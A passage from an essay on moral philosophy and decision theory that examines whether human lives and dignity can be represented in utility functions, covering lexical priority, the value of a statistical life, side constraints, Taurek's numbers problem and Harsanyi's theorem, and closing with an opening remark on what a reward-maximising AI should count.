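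This function fails if the rescuer uses it to calculate expected utilities. A 1 percent chance of saving Ana has an expected utility of 0.01, and a dollar has a utility of 0.5, so the rescuer would take the dollar. Multiplying the money term by a tiny number would only move the problem to smaller probabilities. For lives to have priority under risk too, any chance of saving Ana must be better than any sum of money. That ranking violates the continuity axiom, so no real-valued function can represent it by expected utility.

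A vector-valued utility can represent a value without price by giving each option a pair of numbers instead of one. We average lives and money separately, and compare the averages for lives first. The trip to Ben and Carla then gets (2, 0), the sound boat (1, 0) and the leaky boat (0.01, 0), which is the order most people accept. This method satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity.

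But the ranking it represents is hard to follow in practice. A town that followed it would have to spend its last dollar on the harbour if that lowered anyone's risk of drowning by one in a billion. Money would matter only when two plans carried exactly the same risk of death, which almost never happens. We could ignore risks below one in a million, but a country that ignored a risk just below that level for each of ten million citizens should expect nearly ten of them to die.

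Noggle is sympathetic to the idea behind lexical priority. He argues that we may not sacrifice a person merely to increase total utility, unless the increase comes from saving other people's lives. He thinks a person is worth more than the happiness in her life, as Independence Hall is worth more than its bricks. Adding bricks to another building wouldn't make up for losing the hall. But he finds a weaker version of his claim more plausible, because most people accept large construction projects and driving even though some deaths are sure to result. They think a large enough improvement in enough other lives can justify those deaths.

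### Incomparability

Lexical priority also makes people exchangeable for one another, since Ana and Ben each add 1 to the number of lives. Kant said that what has dignity has no equivalent, which perhaps means that one person is not equivalent to another. In a passage Walden quotes, Velleman says that valuing a person properly involves refusing to compare him with anyone else. On this view, such comparisons are possible but inappropriate. The small-improvement argument goes further. Suppose only Ana and Ben are in danger, the rescuer thinks neither rescue is better than the other, and someone offers her a dollar if she saves Ana.

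1. Saving Ana and getting the dollar is better than saving Ana without it.
2. Saving Ana and getting the dollar is not better than saving Ben.
3. If saving Ana and saving Ben were equally good, anything better than saving Ana would also be better than saving Ben.
4. So the two rescues are not equally good.
5. Neither is better than the other, so they are incomparable.

One reply is that one rescue is better, but the rescuer doesn't know which. Ana might live five years longer than Ben, or he might outlive her, and a dollar is trivial compared with that uncertainty. This explains many real cases. But a dollar would seem no more decisive if the rescuer knew everything about both futures, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

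A supporter of lexical priority can't say that money doesn't count at all when lives are at stake. On her view (1, 1) is better than (1, 0), so the dollar should decide who lives. Someone else might say it, but money would still count in a choice between saving Ana with the dollar and saving her without it, so its importance would depend on the other option.

If the argument succeeds, the rescuer's preferences are incomplete, and we need a set of utility functions to represent them. Suppose one function assigns 10 to Ana's survival and 11 to Ben's, another assigns 11 to Ana's and 10 to Ben's, and both assign 0.001 to a dollar. The two functions rank the rescues in opposite orders, even if a dollar is added to one of them, so the rescuer has no preference between them.

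How such a set handles the three choices depends on how much its functions differ. If every function gives each person a value between 10 and 11, and the values for Ben and Carla are added, saving them scores at least 20 and saving Ana at most 11, so the rescuer should save Ben and Carla. But suppose one function gives Ana 1 and Ben 1,000, and another gives Ana 1,000 and Ben 1. The rescuer then has no preference between saving Ana for certain and a 1 percent chance of saving Ben, because the first function scores these options 1 and 10, while the second scores them 1,000 and 0.01. A little incomparability between people seems plausible, but this much does not.

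The claim that people are incomparable with things is even less plausible. If saving Ana and saving the banknotes were incomparable, neither would be better, and the villains in Walden's film could say that they hadn't chosen the worse option when they took the 300 dollars. Kant put people above any price, which is a stronger claim than that no price is equal to a person.

### A large finite value

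Governments have to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks, and many of them use a large finite figure called the value of a statistical life. In EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency explains the figure with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay 100 dollars, on average, to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. If they all get the reduction, we should expect one fewer death among them. Together they would pay

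100 dollars × 100,000 = 10 million dollars,

which is the value of one statistical life. Economists estimate such figures from choices in which people trade money against risk, such as buying smoke detectors or taking dangerous jobs for higher pay.

The figure doesn't measure what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death, according to the EPA page. To avoid this misunderstanding, the agency proposed stating the value in dollars per one-in-a-million risk. Ten million dollars per statistical life would then become 10 dollars for each such risk, which sounds much less like the price of a person. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is 14.2 million dollars for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from 9.1 million for 2012. The rise reflects changes in prices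 and real incomes, not in people's dignity.

If we treated 14.2 million dollars as the value of a life, we would get the accepted answers about two rescues and the leaky boat. Saving two people would be worth 28.4 million dollars, and a 1 percent chance of saving Ana would be worth 142,000. But we would also have to conclude that we should let Ana drown if the box contained 15 million dollars, which repeats the villains' mistake at a higher price.

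The official figure doesn't commit us to this. Someone who would run a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for 142 dollars needn't accept any sum in return for certain death. We can allow for this by changing the scale of the money term in the earlier function. Let c be 14.2 million dollars, and let

u(n, m) = n + m/(c + m).

We then ask how much money has the same utility as a given chance of saving one life:

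| Chance of saving a life | Sum with the same utility |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 142 dollars |
| 1 percent | about 143,000 dollars |
| 50 percent | 14.2 million dollars |
| 99 percent | about 1.4 billion dollars |
| Certainty | no sum is large enough |

For small risks the function agrees with the official figure, but no amount of money is worth as much as a life the rescuer is certain to save. If she maximises the function's expected value, her preferences satisfy all the axioms, including continuity. So an agent can have a utility function without having a price for everyone. Her trade-offs between money and small risks don't imply that she would accept money for a certain death.

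The function has two weaknesses. First, it requires the value of money to level off, which is plausible for money that one person spends on herself. But money can also buy pain relief for more and more people, and it isn't obvious that the good this does has any limit. Second, what the function permits depends on probability. No fee could justify the villains in killing a child for certain, but 15 million dollars could justify a 50 percent chance of killing one. Most people would think this fee is irrelevant too.

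One possible response is to leave lives out of the calculation. In a January 2026 rule on turbine emissions, EPA said it would stop giving money values to the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other methods, as Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports. A newspaper headline said that the agency now valued human life at "zero dollars". If officials leave the deaths a rule prevents out of the total and then let the total decide, they will make the same decisions as if those lives were worth nothing. But Mondaq also notes that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of health. Where the law protects people regardless of the total, leaving their lives out of it need not make them less safe.

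### Constraints outside the sum

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that rights work in this second way. He called them side constraints, meaning limits on how we may pursue good outcomes. Someone who accepts them first rules out every option that would violate a right, then chooses the option with the highest utility from P, the set of options that remain. Shooting cobras into a school isn't in P, however large the fee and even if the snakes would bite only half the time.

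Constraints leave many choices open, however. Neither trip in the boat violates anyone's rights, so a constraint against killing doesn't determine whether the rescuer should save one person or two, or which boat she should take. It doesn't even forbid her to save the banknotes and let Ana drown, unless there is also a constraint against failing to help. To choose, she needs a way to rank the permitted options, and she could use the function whose money term levels off. Constraints therefore supplement that function, and are needed for the case of the villains, where it gave the wrong answer.

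Small risks are still a problem. Anyone who drives to work has some chance of killing a pedestrian. If the constraint rules out every such chance, nobody may drive, and if it rules out only the larger ones, we need to explain why the line falls where it does. This is one reason some philosophers want to rewrite constraints as values, which they could multiply by probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Lazar rewrites his own theory this way purely so that he can apply decision theory to it.

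### Turning duties into disvalues

"Consequentialising" a moral theory means ranking outcomes so that the acts the theory permits are exactly those with the best outcomes. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's method, which is to take whatever the theory treats as relevant to an action and build it into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If it forbids this absolutely, a broken promise has a negative weight that is lexically prior to everything else.

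This isn't yet enough. Suppose Abe can prevent two other people from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep his promise. But if every broken promise is equally bad, two are worse than one, and he ought to break his.

Amartya Sen and Douglas Portmore, among others, solve the problem with evaluator-relative value, on which different people may rightly rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose Abe can prevent two other people from breaking their promises only by breaking his own, and he counts his own broken promise as 3 units of disvalue and anyone else's as 1. Breaking his promise then produces 3 units of disvalue and keeping it produces 2, so he should keep it. A bystander who counts every broken promise as 1 unit assigns 1 unit to Abe's breaking his promise and 2 to his keeping it, and may properly hope that he breaks it. Portmore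 and others justify the difference by saying that people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

With these numbers, Abe should break his promise if that would prevent four others from breaking theirs. Some people will welcome this, since they think duties give way when enough is at stake. An absolute duty would need a stronger weighting. The philosopher S. A. Schroeder notes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that one could model an absolute ban on lying, roughly, by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But the arithmetic of infinity would cause the same trouble as before. A 1 percent risk of telling a lie would be as bad as certainly telling one, and if someone had to lie once, further lies would make things no worse. Dreier's lexical weight avoids these results, but it makes the smallest risk of lying outweigh everything of lower rank.

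### What one ranking can't capture

Brown argues that some moral theories can't be consequentialised. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right if and only if no alternative would bring about a world that ranks higher. He proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions.

The theory must permit the same outcomes whoever is choosing. Abe's duty fails this condition because he must choose the outcome in which he keeps his promise, while someone else might have to choose the outcome in which Abe breaks it. If we ranked pairs of worlds and points of view instead, we would have to compare one world from Abe's point of view with another from Ben's. No one's choice depends on such a comparison, so many rankings would fit the theory equally well, and none would be the one thing that everybody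 ought to maximise.

This result matters for consequentialism, but not much for utility functions. Decision theory gives each agent a separate function, so a utility function can represent Abe's duty as long as we don't treat it as a measure of how good the world is.

Brown also requires that some option always be right. If a theory absolutely forbids violating anyone's rights, and every option open to Abe would violate someone's, then everything he could do is wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many options always puts at least one at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia article mentions a proposal to rank the outcomes in a circle, so that each is worse than some other. This would represent the dilemma, but no utility function can represent a circular ranking. Dreier instead rejects theories that allow such dilemmas, and Brown also finds them implausible.

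The remaining condition is that if x is right and y is wrong in any choice that includes both, then y is never right when x is available. Brown's example of a theory that violates this is Theodore Sider's, on which an act is right if it produces either the most total welfare or the most welfare for everyone except the agent. Suppose Ana has three options. Equal shares would give her and Ben 1 unit of welfare each, sacrifice would give 1 unit to Ben alone, and selfishness would give 1 unit to Ana alone. On Sider's theory she may choose equal shares or sacrifice, but not selfishness. Without equal shares, she could choose either of the others, because both would produce the same total. This violates the condition because selfishness is wrong in the first choice but right in the second, although sacrifice is right in the first and available in both.

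These permissions can be modelled with two rankings of outcomes, but not with one. The first ranks outcomes by total welfare, and the second by the welfare of everyone except the agent. An act is permitted if no alternative beats it on both rankings. A variant that Portmore discusses gives the agent's own welfare ten times its usual weight in the first ranking. Ana may then keep the last of the water even if Ben would gain slightly more from it, which is the permission Lazar wanted for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia article concedes that ten seems arbitrary. Still, the method shows that a theory can be modelled mathematically even if it is too complicated for one utility function.

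### Whether the reason survives

Even if a function matches a Kantian's judgements about every possible act, she may object that it gets the explanation wrong. W. D. Ross argued that even if broken promises are bad, this is only because it is wrong to break them. If he was right, the badness of a broken promise can't explain why breaking it is wrong.

Christopher Howard raises a similar objection about killing. In his example, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. If killing him is wrong because you should prefer an outcome in which you haven't killed anyone, your reason seems to be concern for your own innocence. Howard thinks the true reason is that the man you would kill has a value that makes it wrong to treat him as a mere means.

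The article in the Stanford Encyclopedia defends consequentialisers against Howard by arguing that an explanation can have several steps. The victim's value as a person may explain why you owe him respect, which may explain why you should prefer not to kill him. Your preference then determines how you rank the outcomes, and the ranking makes the killing wrong. On this account, the explanation starts with the victim and is not self-indulgent.

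This reply shows that a consequentialiser can consistently recognise the victim's dignity, but it is less clear why she needs the ranking. If respect for the man already explains why you should prefer not to kill him, it seems to explain directly why you shouldn't kill him. She might answer that all action aims at making the world go some way, so reasons to act must come from reasons to prefer outcomes, but a Kantian denies this. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, adds that the strategy gives up what made consequentialism attractive. Its appeal was that it looked only at outcomes, which leaves no basic difference between killing and letting die, and the rewritten theory restores that difference. His objection has force against people who want to be consequentialists, but not against someone like Lazar, who uses the ranking only as a tool.

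Philosophers also disagree about whether the rewriting always preserves the judgements. Paul Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) that the rewriting fails even for standard theories such as Kant's, if the result must be a substantive form of consequentialism that gives the same verdicts.

Even if a utility function forbids everything Kant forbids, that proves little about what ultimately matters. It doesn't show that dignity is a kind of utility, because the same method works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia article shows how to "Kantianise" utilitarianism by saying that an act is right if and only if it shows proper respect for humanity, then stipulating that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises pleasure. Nobody would conclude from this that Bentham's own theory was Kantian.

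Two people could have the same utility function for different reasons. One refuses to kill the sixth stranger because of what the stranger is, and the other because she dreads feeling guilty. Both assign the same enormous disvalue to killing someone themselves, so they would act alike in every case the function covers. To find out which of them respects the stranger, we would have to ask how each arrived at that disvalue.

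## Whether value can be added across people

Most of the models that sent the boat to Ben and Carla did so because the values they assigned to Ben's and Carla's survival added up to more than the value they assigned to Ana's. But if a person's survival is good only because it is good for that person, then Ben would gain his life and Carla hers, and nobody would gain two lives, so it is unclear what the total measures.

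### Worse for whom?

Taurek thinks the number of people we can save should not decide whom we save. In his example, six strangers will die without a certain drug. David needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would give the drug to the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines David asking "Worse for whom?" Saving David is worse for each of the five, and saving the five is worse for David. Taurek won't call either outcome worse unless he can say for whom it is worse, or for what purpose.

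On the rocks, his argument comes to this:

1. A stranger's death should matter to the rescuer because of what that stranger loses.
2. Ben loses no more if Carla dies with him than if he dies alone, and the same is true of Carla.
3. So nobody on the other rock stands to lose more than Ana does.
4. So the rescuer has no reason to prefer the other rock merely because two people are on it.

The first step depends on a contrast between people and objects. If a fire threatened six objects that Taurek valued equally, he would save five rather than one, because the five together would be worth five times as much to him. But he cares about a stranger's arm only because the stranger will miss it, so he considers the loss to the person rather than the loss of the person. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which losses to people can't be added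 together and counting losses of people would treat them like objects. Sanders himself thinks the numbers always matter and can sometimes be decisive.

Taurek would toss a coin, which would give each of the three people on the rocks an even chance. He would do the same if there were fifty people on one side. But he thinks the rescuer may also choose either group without tossing a coin.

Taurek also thinks that if David were his friend, he could give David the drug without doing wrong. But liking David seems far too weak an excuse for ignoring a real obligation to save five lives. It wouldn't excuse him if the five had a contract for the drug. He concludes that there was no such obligation. David could also keep the drug if it were his own, and Taurek thinks that anyone else may take David's side.

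Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that permission to put oneself first doesn't pass to other people. Suppose a man may keep his own arm even if giving it up would save a stranger's life. If everyone shared his permission, a bystander who could save either the arm or the life without losing anything would be allowed to save the arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts this, but Parfit knows of nobody else who does. Parfit thinks people may give priority to themselves and to those they love because the loss would be theirs. The rescuer loses nothing by going to either rock, so Ana's permission to save herself doesn't extend to the rescuer.

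Parfit answers David's question similarly. Nobody would blame David for preferring his own survival, and Taurek takes this to show that the five deaths are not a worse outcome. Parfit replies that people can blamelessly prefer the worse of two outcomes when the better one would require too great a sacrifice from them.

### What a sum of suffering is

Taurek also objects that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. The writer C. S. Lewis, whom Parfit quotes, made the same point about toothache. If two people each have a toothache of intensity x, neither suffers 2x, and Lewis concluded that there is no such thing as a sum of suffering.

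Parfit replies that a sum of suffering doesn't have to be felt all at once. One person might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, because she would suffer more in all, even though she would never feel the fifty headaches together. Parfit sees no reason why the sum should have to be felt by one person either. If fifty people have one similar headache each, together they suffer about as much as one person who has all fifty.

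Pains may not simply add up, even within a life. *Value Holism* (Chappell 2011) discusses an experiment in which people held their hands in very cold water for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they did the same and then kept their hands in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. The experimenters thought this was a mistake, but Chappell thinks we should believe people who say that the milder ending made the whole experience less bad. If he is right, fifty headaches needn't be exactly fifty times as bad as one, but they could still be much worse than one, which is all that Parfit needs.

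So a sum of suffering makes sense, but Taurek could accept this and still deny that the comparison between this sum and one person's loss matters morally. He thinks most people agree with him when the harms are unequal, since they would spare one person agony before sparing any number of people minor pain.

Parfit suggests that people who would spare one person agony rather than spare any number of others a minor pain may only be giving priority to whoever would be worst off. To test this, he imagines that many people were in agony yesterday, while one man had a minor pain. Today we can spare the man a day of agony or spare each of the others a day of minor pain. If we help the others, the man will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain, which is no worse than what each of them will have had if we help him. If a thousand of the minor pains would also be worse for him than the agony,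 it is hard to see why sparing him should come first however many others there are.

### Carla's complaint

Parfit thinks equality favours the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have argued for this in more detail. If only Ana and Ben were in danger, the rescuer could reasonably toss a coin. But a rescuer who still tosses a coin when Carla is on Ben's rock too does exactly what she would have done without Carla. In a passage quoted in Doggett's *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, Scanlon says that a person in Carla's position could complain that the coin toss takes no account of the value of saving her life. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, discussed in Pomona College's *Yes Numbers Count* (2019), found it odd that, on the view that the rescuer should still toss a coin, saving one person is better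 than saving nobody but saving two is no better than saving one.

Doggett rejects the argument, and so does Muñoz (2024) in *Each Counts for One*, which compares it to voting. Under both majority rule and a rule that requires unanimity, it makes no difference who holds which preference. Both rules treat voters as equals, since nobody has more power than anyone else. But one more vote always breaks a tie under majority rule, while it may not under the unanimity rule. Taurek's view resembles the unanimity rule, because no group can outvote Ana and she can't outvote them.

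Carla does count for something on Taurek's view. If she were the only one in danger, the rescuer would have to save her, and a rescuer who goes to Ben's rock must not leave Carla behind. So Muñoz seems right that the coin toss doesn't treat Carla as less than an equal. But Carla can still ask why her life should count in those choices but not when Ana is on the other rock.

One compromise is to draw one of the three names and send the boat to that person's rock. Carla's arrival would then raise the chance of a trip to Ben's rock from 1/2 to 2/3. But if Ana's name were drawn, two people would die instead of one, and Parfit thinks fairness doesn't justify the extra death. He says that David's bad luck in needing the whole drug is a kind of natural injustice, but that tossing a coin can only transfer bad luck to other people.

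Kamm also offers an argument that involves no adding:

1. Saving Ben and Carla is better than saving Ben alone.
2. Saving Ben alone and saving Ana are equally good.
3. Whatever is better than one of two equally good options is better than the other.
4. So saving Ben and Carla is better than saving Ana.

In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) thinks Taurek should reject the second step. Ana's survival and Ben's may be good in different ways, so that neither is better but one can't replace the other in a comparison. Muñoz represents this by giving each outcome a number for each person. In the order Ana, Ben, Carla, saving Ana is (1, 0, 0), saving Ben alone is (0, 1, 0), and saving Ben and Carla is (0, 1, 1). One outcome is better than another only if it is higher for someone and lower for nobody. Saving Ben and Carla is then better than saving Ben alone, but not better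 than saving Ana.

No single utility function represents this ranking, because it has gaps. The earlier example of Connie's two poison victims gives the ranking some support, because a dollar didn't seem enough to settle which of them to save. But a second life is a much larger improvement than a dollar. Muñoz grants that saving one person's finger may be neither better nor worse than saving another's, although saving a third person's life is better than either. Most people think that a second life is also a large enough improvement to make saving two people better than saving one. Muñoz finds Taurek's view "extreme, bordering on incredible", but suspects that no argument from neutral premises could refute it.

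### Harsanyi's theorem

Taurek allows numbers to matter in one kind of case. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla had bought the boat together before anyone knew who would be stranded where, and each was equally likely to end up alone. A policy of saving the larger group would give each a 2/3 chance of survival, while tossing a coin would give each a 1/2 chance. All three could agree to the policy out of self-interest, without thinking that two lives are worth more than one. But if Ana knew she would always be on the rock with fewer people, she would have no such reason to agree.

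John Harsanyi thought that moral judgments should always be made as if from such a position. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being each of the people affected, including having their tastes. If there are n people, her expected utility is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n,

so she ranks options by the total. The argument tells us what someone would choose if she didn't know who she was. Ana knows perfectly well that she is alone on her rock, and she could ask why she should be bound by a choice she would have made in ignorance.

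Another theorem, from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took it for granted that we should add, and Harsanyi was the one who finally gave compelling arguments for it. The theorem has three assumptions:

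- Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The social ranking of gambles, which says which are better overall, satisfies them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the social ranking puts them level.

It follows that the social ranking has a utility function of the form

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Each u is one person's utility and each a is a fixed weight. If we also assume that an option is better overall whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, we can choose weights that are all positive.

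An example with two people shows why the formula must be a sum. Suppose one option gives Ana and Ben a utility of 0.5 each for certain, and the other is a coin flip that gives the winner a utility of 1 and the loser 0. Each person's expected utility is 0.5 either way, so both are indifferent, and by the third assumption the options must be equally good. Multiplying their utilities would violate this assumption, because the certain option would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the coin flip would score 0 whoever won. The formula must meet this requirement for every gamble, and only weighted sums do.

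Some people will think the example counts against the theorem. The certain option leaves Ana and Ben equally well off, while the gamble is sure to leave one of them with nothing, and it seems reasonable to care about that difference. The economist Peter Diamond made a related objection in 1967. If saving Ana and saving Ben are equally good, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than picking Ana. But tossing the coin seems fairer. Harsanyi could reply that the description of the outcome should include the unfairness of picking someone without a coin toss. That would protect the axiom, but the value of fairness would then have to be part of somebody's utility, or the third assumption would fail.

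Taurek would reject the second assumption because it requires a complete ranking of outcomes as better or worse overall, and he doubts that any such ranking exists. So the theorem doesn't refute him. It is most effective against someone who agrees that outcomes can be better or worse overall, and that only people's interests make them so, but who doesn't want to add value across people.

### Comparing Ana's units with Ben's

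The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose Ana's utilities for policies X and Y are 1 and 0, and Ben's are 0 and 0.6. With equal weights, X ranks higher, with a total of 1 to Y's 0.6. Doubling Ben's utilities to 0 and 1.2 changes none of his preferences, even among gambles, but Y then ranks higher, with 1.2 to X's 1.

This isn't a flaw in the theorem, because if we already know that X is better overall, we can halve Ben's weight when we double his scale, and the ranking stays the same. But if we want to use the formula to find out which policy is better, giving everyone equal weight doesn't help until we know how a unit on Ana's scale compares with a unit on Ben's. We need to know whether Ana would gain more from X than Ben would gain from Y, though not which of them is better off.

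Many economists have held that comparing one person's losses or gains with another's is meaningless. Parfit points out that on this view, if one person loses an arm and another loses a finger, it makes no sense to suppose that the first has lost more. That is very hard to believe, but it is also hard to make the comparison precise.

One could score each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Ana's utilities for X and Y would then be 1 and 0, Ben's would be 0 and 1, and the policies would tie. But they would also tie if X saved Ana's leg and Y saved Ben's umbrella. Including many more outcomes helps, because losing an umbrella then takes up only a small part of Ben's scale. But someone who cares passionately about how her life goes still gets the same 0-to-1 range as someone who hardly minds.

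In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng measures happiness in a unit taken from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase a person can notice. If X would raise Ana's happiness by ten such steps and Y would raise Ben's by six, X does more good, and doubling the numbers on either person's scale wouldn't change that. The method assumes that one person's smallest noticeable step is worth as much as another's. If Ben notices finer differences than Ana, the same change in his mood might count as more steps, and it isn't obvious that he therefore gains more. The method also measures only happiness, so it leaves out whatever else makes a life go well.

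The boat example requires only a rough comparison. All three people have similar lives ahead of them, so by any sensible method they stand to gain about the same amount. Comparing a painful treatment for Ana with a lost career for Ben is much harder.

### Whether it is a sum of welfare

Even if we can match the scales, the theorem may not support utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, while the utilities in the theorem represent preferences among gambles. In the earlier example of the hours of philosophy, a person's utility was the square root of how much good a day did her. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare, and compare two outcomes:

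| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Second outcome | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A utilitarian prefers the first outcome, but the sum of utilities favours the second. Both people could satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

Amartya Sen made an objection of this kind, and the economist John Weymark developed it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen thought one of Harsanyi's theorems was "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense" and the other was "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse the objection without examining it further. The objection became better known after Weymark surveyed the debate in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012), an essay first published in 1991.

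The objection rests on a point Arrow also made, that other numbers could represent the same preferences among gambles just as well. The preferences alone don't determine which of these numbers, if any, measures the amount of welfare.

Utilitarians can answer that we have no better measure of welfare. John Broome wanted to measure a person's good by how much each gain or loss counts when we weigh them against each other. If we apply Harsanyi's theorem to what is good for people instead of to what they prefer, the same scale weighs Ana's possible gains against her possible losses and her gains against Ben's. In the table, that scale is given by the square roots, not by the numbers 9 and 4, so it is unclear why we should call those numbers the amounts of welfare.

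Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, argues along similar lines that words such as "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity. Sen and Weymark ask whether Harsanyi's utilities match the true amounts of well-being. If there were no true amounts, Harsanyi did as much for utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a different reply from Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark accepts that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but doesn't think it settles the normative question.

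Greaves's answer is persuasive if a good life has many ingredients and no natural unit, but less so if welfare is just happiness and happiness comes in noticeable steps, as Ng suggests. Welfare would then be a definite quantity, and people's utilities might not be proportional to it. So a utilitarian who relies on Edgeworth's unit to compare Ana with Ben can't also dismiss Sen's objection by saying that welfare has no unit of its own.

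### The separateness of persons

It may be reasonable for Ana to have a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because she is the one who will benefit. If Ben has the pain and Carla gets the benefit, the total may be the same, but nothing makes up for Ben's loss. The political philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarians overlook this difference. They apply a principle that suits one person's choices about her own life to a whole society, as if its members were parts of a single person. Robert Nozick made a similar objection. This kind of objection also applies to Parfit's argument about headaches, which moves from one life to many.

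Even if the objection is right, the number of people who suffer may still matter. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) compares relieving five people who each suffer a pain of x with relieving one person who suffers 5x. The totals are equal, but Taurek's concern with what each person loses seems to favour the one who suffers most. Someone could agree with him that five people's pains don't make one greater loss and still think that all five should count for something.

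Chappell goes further in *Separate people have independent value*, where he claims that only those who aggregate fully respect the separateness of persons. Someone who wants either fudge or chocolate may stop wanting one after getting the other. But if she wants each for its own sake, she prefers getting both to getting one. Similarly, Chappell thinks that if the rescuer cares about Ben and Carla independently, she will want to save two people more than she wants to save one. He contrasts Amy, who wants each person to flourish, with Jim, who only wants the worst-off person to be as well off as possible. Jim stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds someone worse off. Chappell thinks even Scanlon's appeal to Carla's complaint doesn't go far enough if it allows Ben's presence to make Carla's rescue any less important.

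Amy is clearly better than Jim, but Jim isn't much like Taurek's rescuer. The rescuer wants Carla to live whatever happens to anyone else, and she prefers saving Ben and Carla to saving Ben alone. But she doesn't think her concern for those two people outweighs her concern for Ana. To criticise her, Chappell has to assume that equally strong concerns for different people combine, as desires for different treats do. This is easy to accept for treats, because one person eats both. Taurek asked whether concerns also combine when the benefits go to different people.

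Chappell also distinguishes three meanings of the separateness of persons: that no number of small harms outweighs a large one, that trade-offs between people are harder to justify than trade-offs within a life, and that each person matters independently. He thinks only the last is obvious, and that utilitarians can accept it. But Rawls's objection is closer to the second. Chappell replies that trade-offs between people involve more reasons on both sides, which raises the stakes without making the trade-offs harder to justify. This is a good reply to the complaint that nothing makes up for Ben's loss, because if we refuse to harm Ben, Carla goes without a larger benefit, and nothing makes up for that either. It doesn't answer someone who thinks we should also consider whether Ben was already worse off than Carla, which a sum of their gains and losses ignores.

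### Goodness tethered to creatures

Christine Korsgaard objects to adding value across people because she thinks that everything good is good for someone. Her book *Fellow Creatures*, as quoted in Kahn's *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, traces all goodness and badness to what is "good-for or bad-for creatures", and she calls such goodness "tethered". She had already concluded in *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993) that the sum of different people's happiness is not, as such, a value. Ana's happiness is good for Ana and Ben's is good for Ben, but the sum of the two isn't good for anyone.

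Some things are good for several people together. Korsgaard mentions the birth of a child, which may be good for a couple, and a treaty, which may be good for a nation. But these goods depend on a relationship between the people and don't come from adding up what is good for each person. Ben and Carla merely happen to be on the same rock, so the survival of both is not a good of this kind.

Korsgaard contrasts her view with the view that happiness is good in itself, wherever it occurs. If so, it is natural to think that two people's happiness is better than one's. But value doesn't have to add up across people, even if it doesn't depend on being good for someone. Moore thought that the value of a whole could differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Chappell, in his work on holism, argues that how much value a life adds to the world may depend on which other lives there are. He rejects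 simply summing the value of lives, partly because this implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish.

Tethered value doesn't rule out adding either. Korsgaard admits in a note that someone could accept her general view and still think that values can be added across people. That person would have to give up the usual justification, that saving two people puts more goodness into the world. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't rely on that justification. Its third assumption, that two outcomes are equally good overall if everyone is indifferent between them, is what we would expect if all goodness were tethered. Every term in his sum is somebody's utility, and the total can represent how to weigh one person's good against another's without being a further good that belongs to nobody.

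Korsgaard would more naturally reject Harsanyi's second assumption. She thinks morality is about how people should relate to one another, not about what they should bring about, so she doesn't need a complete ranking of outcomes. But this view of morality doesn't follow from the claim that everything good is good for someone.

The rescuer still has to choose where to go. If she respects all three people, Ben's good gives her a reason to go to his rock, and Carla's good gives her another. Neither reason depends on a total, and together they seem stronger than her one reason to go to Ana. That would be enough to decide where to take the boat, but not to decide how many headaches are as bad as a death, or whether Ana's leg matters more than Ben's career. For those comparisons she would need a common scale, which respect for each person doesn't provide.

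## What a utility-maximising AI should count

Many AI systems choose actions by maximising a number. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward over time. Before such a system is used, its designers have to decide what the number measures and put everything it counts on a common scale.

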